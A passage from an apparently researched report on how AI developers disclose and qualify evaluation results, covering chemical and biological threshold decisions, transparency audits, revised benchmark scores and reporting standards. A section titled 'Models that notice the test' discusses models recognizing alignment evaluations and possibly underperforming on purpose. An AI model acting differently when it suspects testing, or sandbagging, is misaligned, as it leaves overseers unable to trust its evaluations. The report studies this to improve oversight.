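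In the human evaluations, experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, five biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The organizers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This finding counts against the company's conclusion about the threshold, which concerns replacing specialists. But all the teams used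 the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it.

Anthropic listed four weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misleading summaries of published findings, and badly calibrated technical advice. It concluded that a model with these weaknesses can't stand in for a leading specialist.

| Step | Support in the system card |
|---|---|
| The model performs like strong human candidates on the RNA task | Argued, with scores and a described baseline |
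| Success on the task isn't enough for weapons development | Argued briefly, since sequence design is only one early part of the work |
| The model has four serious weaknesses | Argued from experts' reports, mostly without numbers |
| The released model shares the weaknesses of the version the experts used | Asserted |
| A capable team couldn't make up for the weaknesses | Mostly asserted, although Anthropic says that gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted despite repeated effort |
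| Some stronger result would have crossed the threshold | Not specified |

The fourth step is an elicitation problem. The experts generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, which refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous tasks. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the final model. It says it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model, but gives no measurements. It also admits that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. Claims that a model cannot do something are most vulnerable to this kind of error when they rest on the model's weaknesses, because a better version might show fewer of them.

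The fifth step matters more. A model can be dangerous without being a leading specialist on its own, because the threshold assumes a capable team that can check its work. Such a team might catch misleading summaries and impractical plans. It would have more trouble supplying ideas that none of its members had, so the first weakness is the best argument for Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic also reasons that Mythos 5.1 made only modest gains over Mythos 5 and didn't overcome the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. But in June it had called its decision about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those for previous models and thought that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". It didn't specify how many areas would be enough to cross the threshold.

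The CB-2 threshold changed between April and June. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April system card, a model then crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" teams with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By June, the definition required the model to substitute for scarce experts and no longer included the comparison with COVID-19. That month, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is close to the April wording, although the April definition also required a higher level of destruction. A claim that a model is "below CB-2" therefore needs to include the date or the definition.

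Anthropic released its September model, Mythos 5.1, without first submitting it to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). METR's assessment covered AI research but not biology.

As of November, Anthropic had still not specified in advance what score would meet the CB-2 threshold. In a new exercise, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher score would have met the threshold. Anthropic could have announced beforehand that, for example, an average of 6 would meet it. Mowshowitz doubts that the present method would detect a dangerous model in advance.

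A number makes the disagreement clear, though it doesn't settle it. For the automation of AI research, one of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, shortly before the November release, estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that the model stayed below the threshold. The estimate leaves room for both views, since 1.9 is just under a doubling and 3 is well over it.

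### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard that also covers human baselines, would make many of these gaps visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six categories:

- how the test relates to a specific threat
- how the developer built and graded the test
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the model performed
- how people or other comparison groups performed
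- how the developer interpreted the results

The standard includes examples of reporting that its creators consider exemplary. Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge a published report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details the others left out, but all three had gaps. Sample questions and full lists of elicitation conditions were among the weakest areas.

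Anthropic's September 2026 card does well on several categories for the RNA task, explaining the connection to weapons, the time and token limits, the number of attempts and the human comparison group. It is weakest on interpretation because it doesn't say what result would have changed the conclusion.

STREAM is mainly a standard for benchmarks, while the September decision depended on panels of experts and on exercises with a few teams. A developer could therefore meet STREAM's criteria for every benchmark and still say little about its most important evidence. Readers would need similar facts about the panels, including the number of experts, their fields, how long they worked and how much they disagreed. The number matters because, with only three chemists, one score of 0 could reflect a weakness in the model, an unusual task or one expert's trouble using the model.

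Developers have good reason to leave out some details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they withhold some chemical and biological results entirely because the results are sensitive. A sample question about a pathogen, for example, could help an attacker. But developers can normally disclose the number of attempts, or the average rating that would have changed a decision, without that risk.

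### Stein-Perlman's critique and the best reply

Stein-Perlman also objected mainly to missing explanations. He argued in June 2025 that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' claims that their models were safe, because they rarely explained why strong scores meant the models lacked dangerous abilities.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was reaching its limit, and on the others it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew that o3 hadn't already reached that point. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than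 Claude Opus 4, but that comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

Stein-Perlman also found that the stated interpretation of a test could change between releases. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said one biology test was now too easy to rule anything out. It reported the same test for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

The best reply is that an unsupported claim can still be true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability. Stein-Perlman accepts this in individual cases. He thinks that the model in Meta's cybersecurity tests wasn't dangerous, even though its score rose from 5% to 100%, and that Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest safety.

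Tests can also exaggerate danger. The simulated networks in AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended company. Anthropic says that getting the most out of a model in science still takes expertise both in the science and in using language models, which many attackers lack. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate the risk.

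A developer can also avoid relying on a claim that its model cannot do something. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so it treats the model as if it could and applies the corresponding safeguards. It also restricted access to advanced biology research, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. If these safeguards work, a wrong judgment about the model's ability does less damage. This approach fits Anthropic's February 2026 policy change, which *Section 2* of the outside summary describes as a move from simple verdicts on thresholds to overall assessments of risk.

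The reply is a better defense of some of the decisions than of the reports. Uncertainty in both directions is a reason to write "we don't know", which is a weaker claim than "the model doesn't cross the threshold". Relying on safeguards also requires evidence that they work. Anthropic's 2026 cards explain far more than the reports Stein-Perlman criticized, and they include evidence against the company's own conclusions. But he also asked companies to say what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy, and Mowshowitz was still asking for this 17 months later.

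### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it an opportunity to break a rule.

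The 96% doesn't mean the model changed its behavior that often, or that it was always sure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own tests. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge rated the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

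Even this figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticizes the system card for offering almost no estimate of either. If a model follows rules more carefully when it suspects a test, good results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Among the limitations of its risk assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes.

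A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. A failure is even harder to interpret, because a model that recognized the test may not have done its best. Anthropic said in September that its monitoring had found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. That is useful evidence, but the helpful-only version occasionally refused or made a weak effort, which shows that low scores on biology tasks can have causes other than lack of ability.

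AISI's 96% comes from tests of behavior, so it can't be applied to tests of biological or cyber ability. A developer that claims a model cannot do something should report how often the model recognized the tests behind that claim, how it measured this, and whether scores changed when the model was less aware of being tested. Anthropic ran experiments on Mythos 5 that suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, and this method could help developers check whether scores change.

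## What release documents disclose and what they leave out

Companies publish many more scores than explanations of how they obtained them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,843 published results for 5,816 models in June 2026 and found that nearly all lacked at least one basic setting.

### How the audit worked

The researchers took the results from Every Eval Ever, a shared database with contributions from 30 organizations. Its software converts the records of common testing programs into a single format. Other results come from public leaderboards or volunteers. A second source describes the benchmarks in summaries that a language model writes from each benchmark's paper and web pages.

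Reuel and colleagues then labeled every score with up to five levels of detail. For the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH, the levels are the MATH family of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced section, and accuracy as the measure. With the full label, a reader can avoid comparing a score on one section with a score on the whole test.

The researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators and policy specialists to decide what a report should contain. They ask only for settings that a published report could plausibly include. A result on an ordinary benchmark is incomplete without both the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could produce. A result on an agent benchmark also needs the evaluation plan and the limits on each attempt.

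| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one of these settings | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Agent results that lack the plan and the limits | 100% |
| Basic settings filled in, where developers and outsiders both reported the same model and benchmark (180 pairs) | 0.0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with a single reporter | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Descriptive fields filled in for the median benchmark, out of 28 | 10.7% |

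The first row has fewer results than the whole database because it counts each combination of model, benchmark and measure once.

### Could extraction errors explain these figures?

A field can be blank because the publisher never stated the fact or because the software didn't pick it up. Reuel and colleagues count both as missing and write that evaluators may omit facts "by choice or because the information was not captured".

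The second cause probably accounts for some of the blanks. A rate of exactly 100% for agent benchmarks is suspicious, since some publishers do state their limits. Deng and colleagues gave theirs as 50 turns, and OpenAI mentions a 300-turn limit in a footnote. Software that copies a table of scores would miss that footnote, as well as the caption in which Anthropic describes the standard settings for Claude Fable 5. Outside testers' settings are more likely to reach the database because many testers use programs that record them automatically. The 0.0% therefore shows that developers' settings don't reach the database, but it doesn't show that developers never publish them.

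The 10.7% median, or three fields out of 28, is even less informative about what benchmark creators wrote. It mostly reflects how many benchmarks the researchers had generated summaries for. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one of these automatically written summaries, so the median benchmark has none. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a summary have 93% of their fields filled and those without have 11%.

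The software also makes errors in matching names. In samples of 200 names of each kind, it correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors are independent, all three names are right for only about 66% of results. The errors hardly affect the 96.5% figure, because a wrong name doesn't change whether a temperature setting was recorded. They could affect the 98.2% with a single reporter, because a benchmark listed under two names can be counted as two benchmarks with one reporter each. But even if the software missed as many shared pairs as it found, that proportion would fall only to about 96.3%.

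Results missing from the database could matter more, and Reuel and colleagues expect them to differ systematically from those in it. Individual benchmarks also vary widely around the average. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning, 41.4% of the models had results from at least two organizations.

The researchers could compare scores from different organizations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Matching errors could inflate this figure. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the software may have treated two different models as one.

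The audit's basic settings also include temperature, which many readers could do without, but omit the settings that matter most. The harness and the reasoning effort changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points, yet an ordinary benchmark result can pass the audit's minimum check without reporting either. Even a poor test can be fully documented, and Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as evidence that a test is good.

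### What people found by reading the documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) relied less on software and reached a similar conclusion about developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then challenge the results.

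| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The abilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages | 7 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

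No company in the index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test data. This is the most serious gap, because an overlap figure would help readers judge whether memorized answers explain a high score. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published code and prompts for their capability tests, and neither was competing for the top of the leaderboards. The index covers models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it doesn't reflect the longer system cards of 2026.

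The average company scored 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the criteria changed in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were new. The list of companies also changed, and only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 in 2024. Some companies did withdraw information, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

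Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Wan and colleagues conclude from this range that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company cares about it. Effort certainly played a part, since the average score rose by almost 10 points after companies corrected or clarified their entries.

Some facts are public but hard to find. For six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched the public documents and had an AI agent do the same. Of the 100 questions per company, there were on average 13 where the agent found relevant information the researchers had overlooked, and eight where it missed information they had found. Most of the overlooked facts were about how the models are used rather than how they were tested, but if specialists spending weeks on the task miss that much, an ordinary customer will miss more.

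### Facts left out or placed elsewhere

Some facts don't appear in any document. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for Astra on its internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel, a lead author of *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, who found that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 50 items, the two rates would mean about two errors against six, a difference that could be chance, but with 5,000 items chance would not plausibly explain it.

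Other facts appear only in footnotes, though they change the meaning of claims much higher up. OpenAI opened its announcement by saying that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but explained the special harness used for that result only in a footnote. It also wrote that Astra "sets new records across a suite of math and science evaluations". On three of the science tests in its table, the only other model with a score is OpenAI's Sol, and on one of those Astra leads by 0.4 points. According to a footnote, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have no scores because they refuse most of the questions. OpenAI doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have none.

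A reader may also need another company's document to interpret a score. On BenchCAD, the test of computer-aided design, OpenAI lists 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Fable 5.1. In a footnote, it says that Claude's scores reflect three modifications to the test and refers readers to Anthropic's system card. It doesn't say whether Astra was tested with the same modifications, so a reader who looks them up in Anthropic's card still won't know whether the two scores are comparable.

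Translations of the same announcement can include different scores. The Dutch version of OpenAI's announcement has a row for Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, the easier part of a mathematics benchmark, on which a model other than Astra has the highest score, 90.2%. The English version has only Tier 4, on which Astra leads with 97.6%. The Dutch table also lists an older Gemini model in the same section, so OpenAI may have dropped the row by accident while updating the English table.

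### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI changed several scores in the Astra announcement on the day of the launch without telling readers. It put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and published it again that afternoon. The company told Fortune that it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Forlini compared copies saved by an internet archive and found changes to five benchmarks:

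| Benchmark and model | First version | After republication | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination benchmark, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
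| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score was also 83% on the evening of September 4, before returning to its original value. TNW concluded that the changes mostly favored Astra. Three of the five benchmark changes did, while those to ExploitBench and HealthBench Professional favored other models.

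OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". The claim about variation is plausible. The FrontierMath scores fit a test with 41 problems, so the drop from 87.8% to 78% would be four problems, and two runs could differ by that much. But variation between runs doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced a published score three times. Readers couldn't tell which run or setting had produced each value, or why OpenAI later preferred another.

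The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the run at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced the first result with the better one, following its stated rule of reporting the highest score at any effort level.

OpenAI has given two explanations of Sol's ExploitBench score that favor different numbers. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol, which makes 5.5% the relevant score. But its footnote says real customers wouldn't face the turn limit, which makes 11.5% sound more relevant. Both may be true, but a customer still doesn't know which score to expect.

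Reuel and Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. The archived copies don't establish that this happened, and OpenAI later reversed the largest change in Astra's own scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the revisions. He told Forlini that the model version, settings and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He proposed that a company revising a score should report what changed in the test, which would have taken a few lines in OpenAI's post.

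Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added a dated changelog to the front of the model's system card. Charts in three sections had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", so readers had been attributing scores to the wrong version of the model. Anthropic also corrected the effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort". It included both the old and new wording in the changelog. It also disclosed there that it had changed one of Fable 5's safeguards since the launch, but not whether this could affect any score.

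OpenAI also keeps a dated log, but in a different document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In an entry for September 22 at the start of the card, the company says it revised Astra's scores on the HealthBench tests because of a misconfiguration. It doesn't give the old scores or describe the mistake, but someone who had relied on those scores would know to check them again. The launch announcement, which has many more readers, has no such log.

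### FrontierMath and undisclosed interests

A company can also leave out its connection to the people who made the test. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI had built the benchmark from new, unpublished problems so that models couldn't have memorized the answers.

OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath. Meyer (2025) explains in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until the day of the demonstration. Mathematicians who had contributed problems didn't know about the funding, which became controversial when a contractor for Epoch AI complained online.

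Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI had kept back a separate set to check results independently and had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't use the material for training.

This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But access can help a developer even without training on the answers, for example by showing which skills the model should practice or which tools it needs. Readers who believed that nobody outside Epoch AI had seen the problems therefore probably trusted the 25% score too much.

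Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and measured about 10%. OpenAI's earlier, higher score could still have been honest. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the released model wasn't necessarily the one in the demonstration. But the lower score was a better guide for customers because it measured the model they could use and didn't come from the company selling it.

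OpenAI reports Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in its announcement and quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI calling the moment the "end of one era, start of another". It doesn't mention that it had funded FrontierMath, or say whether it could see the Tier 4 problems. By September 2026, the funding had been public knowledge for well over a year. Such a disclosure can fit in a footnote. Wan and colleagues used one on their first page to disclose that Kevin Klyman had started working at Google, one of the companies they scored, after they had finalized the scores.

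### Which reasons for omission hold up

Test security is a good reason to keep questions and answers private, but disclosing the number of items, the grading method or the reasoning effort wouldn't help anyone cheat. If a developer can't publish its code and prompts without revealing the questions, it can let an independent tester run the benchmark or publish a few sample items.

Companies can justify withholding working attacks on software and some biology results because publishing them could help an attacker. But they can often choose a level of detail that is safe to publish. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they withhold other information, yet Wan and colleagues found that both disclose enough about how they protect their models from theft.

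Competition can justify some omissions but not others. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies hide their computing power because they see it as an advantage over rivals, and their training data because of copyright lawsuits. A company being sued may not want to confirm that it trained on a particular text, or even to disclose how much its training data overlaps with a test. Readers still need to allow for the possibility that the model memorized test material. A company may also want to protect valuable prompts in its harness, but it can still name the harness, state its limits and say whether customers can use it, as some of its competitors already do.

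IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all of the index's questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so without much commercial harm. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it had less to lose by disclosing its methods.

Liability may help explain why 12 companies published capability tests at release but only four published risk tests. Good capability scores help sell a product, but Wan and colleagues note that evidence of a risk could help someone sue. This makes a missing risk result less reassuring, because a company has more reason to withhold a bad result than a good one.

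Readability is a good reason to keep most settings out of an announcement, since few customers want to know the temperature. But it doesn't justify omitting a setting, such as Fable 5's harness on SWE-bench Pro, from a long system card. Reuel and colleagues' website serves both kinds of reader by displaying the same record as a list of missing fields for researchers and as a plain sentence for everyone else, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

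Lack of time is the weakest of these reasons. Tests change until the last days before a launch, as Chen says, but the company chooses the launch date and can label a score as provisional. When Wan and colleagues asked companies for transparency reports, one replied that its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers in the index all sell mainly to businesses.

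## Which qualifications standards and laws require, and a claim rewritten to include them

A launch announcement doesn't have room for every fact about every test, so a company needs a way to choose which facts to include. A simple rule is that a qualification is required if omitting it could change the reader's conclusion.

The test is whether a claim, as a reader would understand it, still stands once the missing fact is added. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and its results table implied that Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same puzzle games. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, but 62.7% in the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%. A reader who learns this will stop believing that Astra has nearly solved the benchmark, but will still believe that it beats Sol. The saturation claim should therefore state the harness, while the claim that Astra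 beats Sol needs it only if it gives the margin.

A fact can also matter for one benchmark but not another. Claude Fable 5's fallback to an older model probably made almost no difference to its SWE-bench Pro score, but readers of its GPQA Diamond score need to know about it.

Almost any setting might matter in theory, so "could change" has to mean more than a bare possibility. Developers can go by measured effects. Harnesses have changed agents' scores by tens of points, so a score on an agent benchmark nearly always needs a qualification about the harness. Luck typically moves a score on SWE-bench Verified by a point or two, which matters mainly when the lead is narrow. Sometimes nobody has measured the effect, as when a company hasn't checked its training data for test questions, and the qualification is then that the check wasn't done.

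The facts a claim should include also depend on who will read it. A claim addressed to the general public should include facts that would matter to any large group of likely users, while a sales document for banks can leave out facts that don't matter to banks.

The test has an obvious weakness because developers apply it to their own claims. Readers can't object to a missing fact if they don't know about it. Reporting templates and laws can help by specifying in advance which facts developers must report.

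### Four kinds of claim and the facts they need

| Claim | Facts it needs | A fact that changed the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model got this score | Model version, set of items, harness, reasoning effort, number of runs and how the developer combined them | Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| It is better than a rival | The same facts for both models, who tested each, the margin of error of the difference, and which rivals are missing | Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2.4 points on FrontierCode, with an added instruction that Fable 5.1 didn't have |
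| It can do this kind of work | What the items cover and leave out, how often the model succeeds on repeated attempts, whether customers get the tested setup, and results from real work | Maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests |
| It can't do this dangerous thing | How hard the evaluators tried, the number of attempts and their limits, refusals, signs that the model recognized the test, and the result that would have changed the verdict | Better elicitation raised a model's score on Meta's cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100% |

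The facts in the first row also support the claims in the other rows, because each of those claims starts from a score. But a complete first row doesn't make a claim about work any safer, because a test's settings don't show what maintainers would accept.

For chemical and biological tests, the STREAM standard already lists most of the facts in the last row.

### Two templates from researchers

Three groups of researchers have proposed forms with confusingly similar names. Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* is the audit of published results described earlier. *EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), presents a short form for developers to fill in when they release a model. Jo and Wilson's "Evaluation Card" is a list of questions about what a score means.

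Dhar and colleagues began with 68 papers about the reporting of evaluations and sorted the complaints into three groups: people couldn't repeat the tests, couldn't find or understand the results, or couldn't hold anyone responsible for them. The form has fields for the input types, output types and languages that the developer tested. For each ability, it lists the benchmark, the metric (the rule that turns answers into a number), the score, and whether the prompt included worked examples. Other fields cover safety tests, outside risk assessments and footnotes.

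The researchers then tried to complete the form for three models from public documents:

| Model | Capability scores found | Scores with a stated metric | Safety scores found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B Instruct) | 9 | 9 | One average over six datasets |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | 5 | None |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | 0 | None |

The announcement for the Qwen model mentioned training in 119 languages. Dhar and colleagues went through the benchmarks one at a time and could confirm tests in 63. This gap matters because someone who wants to use the model in one of the other languages would probably take the announcement as evidence that it works there. The missing metrics matter less. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, readers will almost always be right to assume that the score is the share of correct answers.

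The form would not have revealed the problem with Astra's score, because it has no separate field for the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of runs or the margin of error. A developer could put these facts in the footnotes, but could also enter "ARC-AGI-3" and "99.9%" in the right boxes and leave the footnotes empty. The form dates from when a test setup consisted mainly of a model and a prompt.

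Dhar and colleagues' most unusual proposal is that every report link to a form for challenging its claims after publication, name the team that has to respond, and state how long a response will take. Readers could have used such a form to ask why OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back again.

Jo and Wilson's card has four questions, which a developer would answer in prose, and almost no boxes for settings. What should a higher score mean? Which distinct skills, if any, do the tasks require? Which sources of variation did the evaluator average over, and which were held fixed? Do the conclusions still hold if the analysis starts from a different theory of capability?

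Their own experiment illustrates an answer to the third question. They allowed for the limited number of test questions and for changes in wording. They held the model's settings constant, didn't let it choose the best of several answers, and didn't test the effect of a long earlier conversation.

For ARC-AGI-3, the question of what a higher score means is central to the dispute. With the Standard harness, a higher score partly reflects a model's note-taking, but with the Provider Adapter it hardly does. A company that had to write down what its scores meant would almost certainly have noticed this difference when putting both kinds of score in one row.

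Giving four thoughtful answers for every benchmark would take a lot of work. OpenAI's results table for Astra has 40 rows, so it would need 160 answers, too many for a system card. A system card could include the answers for the few benchmarks behind the main claims, where a misreading also does the most harm.

### NIST's guidance on qualified claims

The most official guidance comes from NIST, the American standards agency. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff who test AI systems, and it covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. In July 2026, an international best-practice document still linked to this first draft.

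The draft includes a practice on reporting "qualified claims". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the American government, it advises evaluators not to overgeneralize from their results and to include confidence intervals or standard errors. Evaluators should also consider publishing results for individual items along with the totals, which would let outsiders make paired comparisons of models with similar scores.

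Researchers at Princeton University supported the practice in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and asked for more. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes consistency across runs and resistance to small changes in wording, improved only slightly.

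They therefore want NIST to warn that a single run doesn't establish a reliable ability, and that a more accurate model isn't necessarily more dependable. They also want claims to specify whether a person will check the work, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may help someone who reviews its output but be a poor replacement for that person. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. But the suggestion about human checking needs no new data. It follows from the opening test, because the reader's conclusion is usually a decision about how to use the model.

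NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. NAAIMES, a network of bodies from nine countries and the European Union that work on testing advanced AI, wrote it for independent evaluators. The document does not cover interpreting results or testing agents, although many of its practices apply to agent tests.

Even so, one of its distinctions helps with comparison tables. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompt and settings depends on what they want to learn. A test of what a model can do at its best, for example, may require settings chosen for that model. By this standard, both of ARC Prize's harnesses are legitimate, as long as nobody mixes their scores in one comparison.

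In July 2026, NIST published another draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which provides a template for public documents about AI models and datasets. NIST plans to submit the finished version to the international standards process. The draft's "shall" requirements apply only to those who choose to claim that they follow it.

The basic template doesn't require a developer to report any evaluation. A more detailed default version recommends reporting methods, metrics and results, and leaves confidence intervals optional. It also recommends reporting any limits the tests revealed that users wouldn't expect. This last recommendation comes closest to the test of whether a fact could change the reader's conclusion.

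The template covers only the model, not the filters and other software around it. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature. The harness and the fallback are part of the system, so a document that follows the template could omit both. The default version does require an identifier for each version of the document, partly to account for corrections. Under that rule, OpenAI's launch announcement would have needed a new identifier every time its scores changed.

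### Duties to publish

None of these templates is binding. Several laws do impose binding requirements, but most of these laws concern dangerous abilities, and the reports they require are often intended mainly for regulators.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025 | Records of tests and their results, available to the authorities on request |
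| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, with most leading developers signed up | Detailed reports on risk tests for the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, a public summary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public summary of assessments of catastrophic risk |
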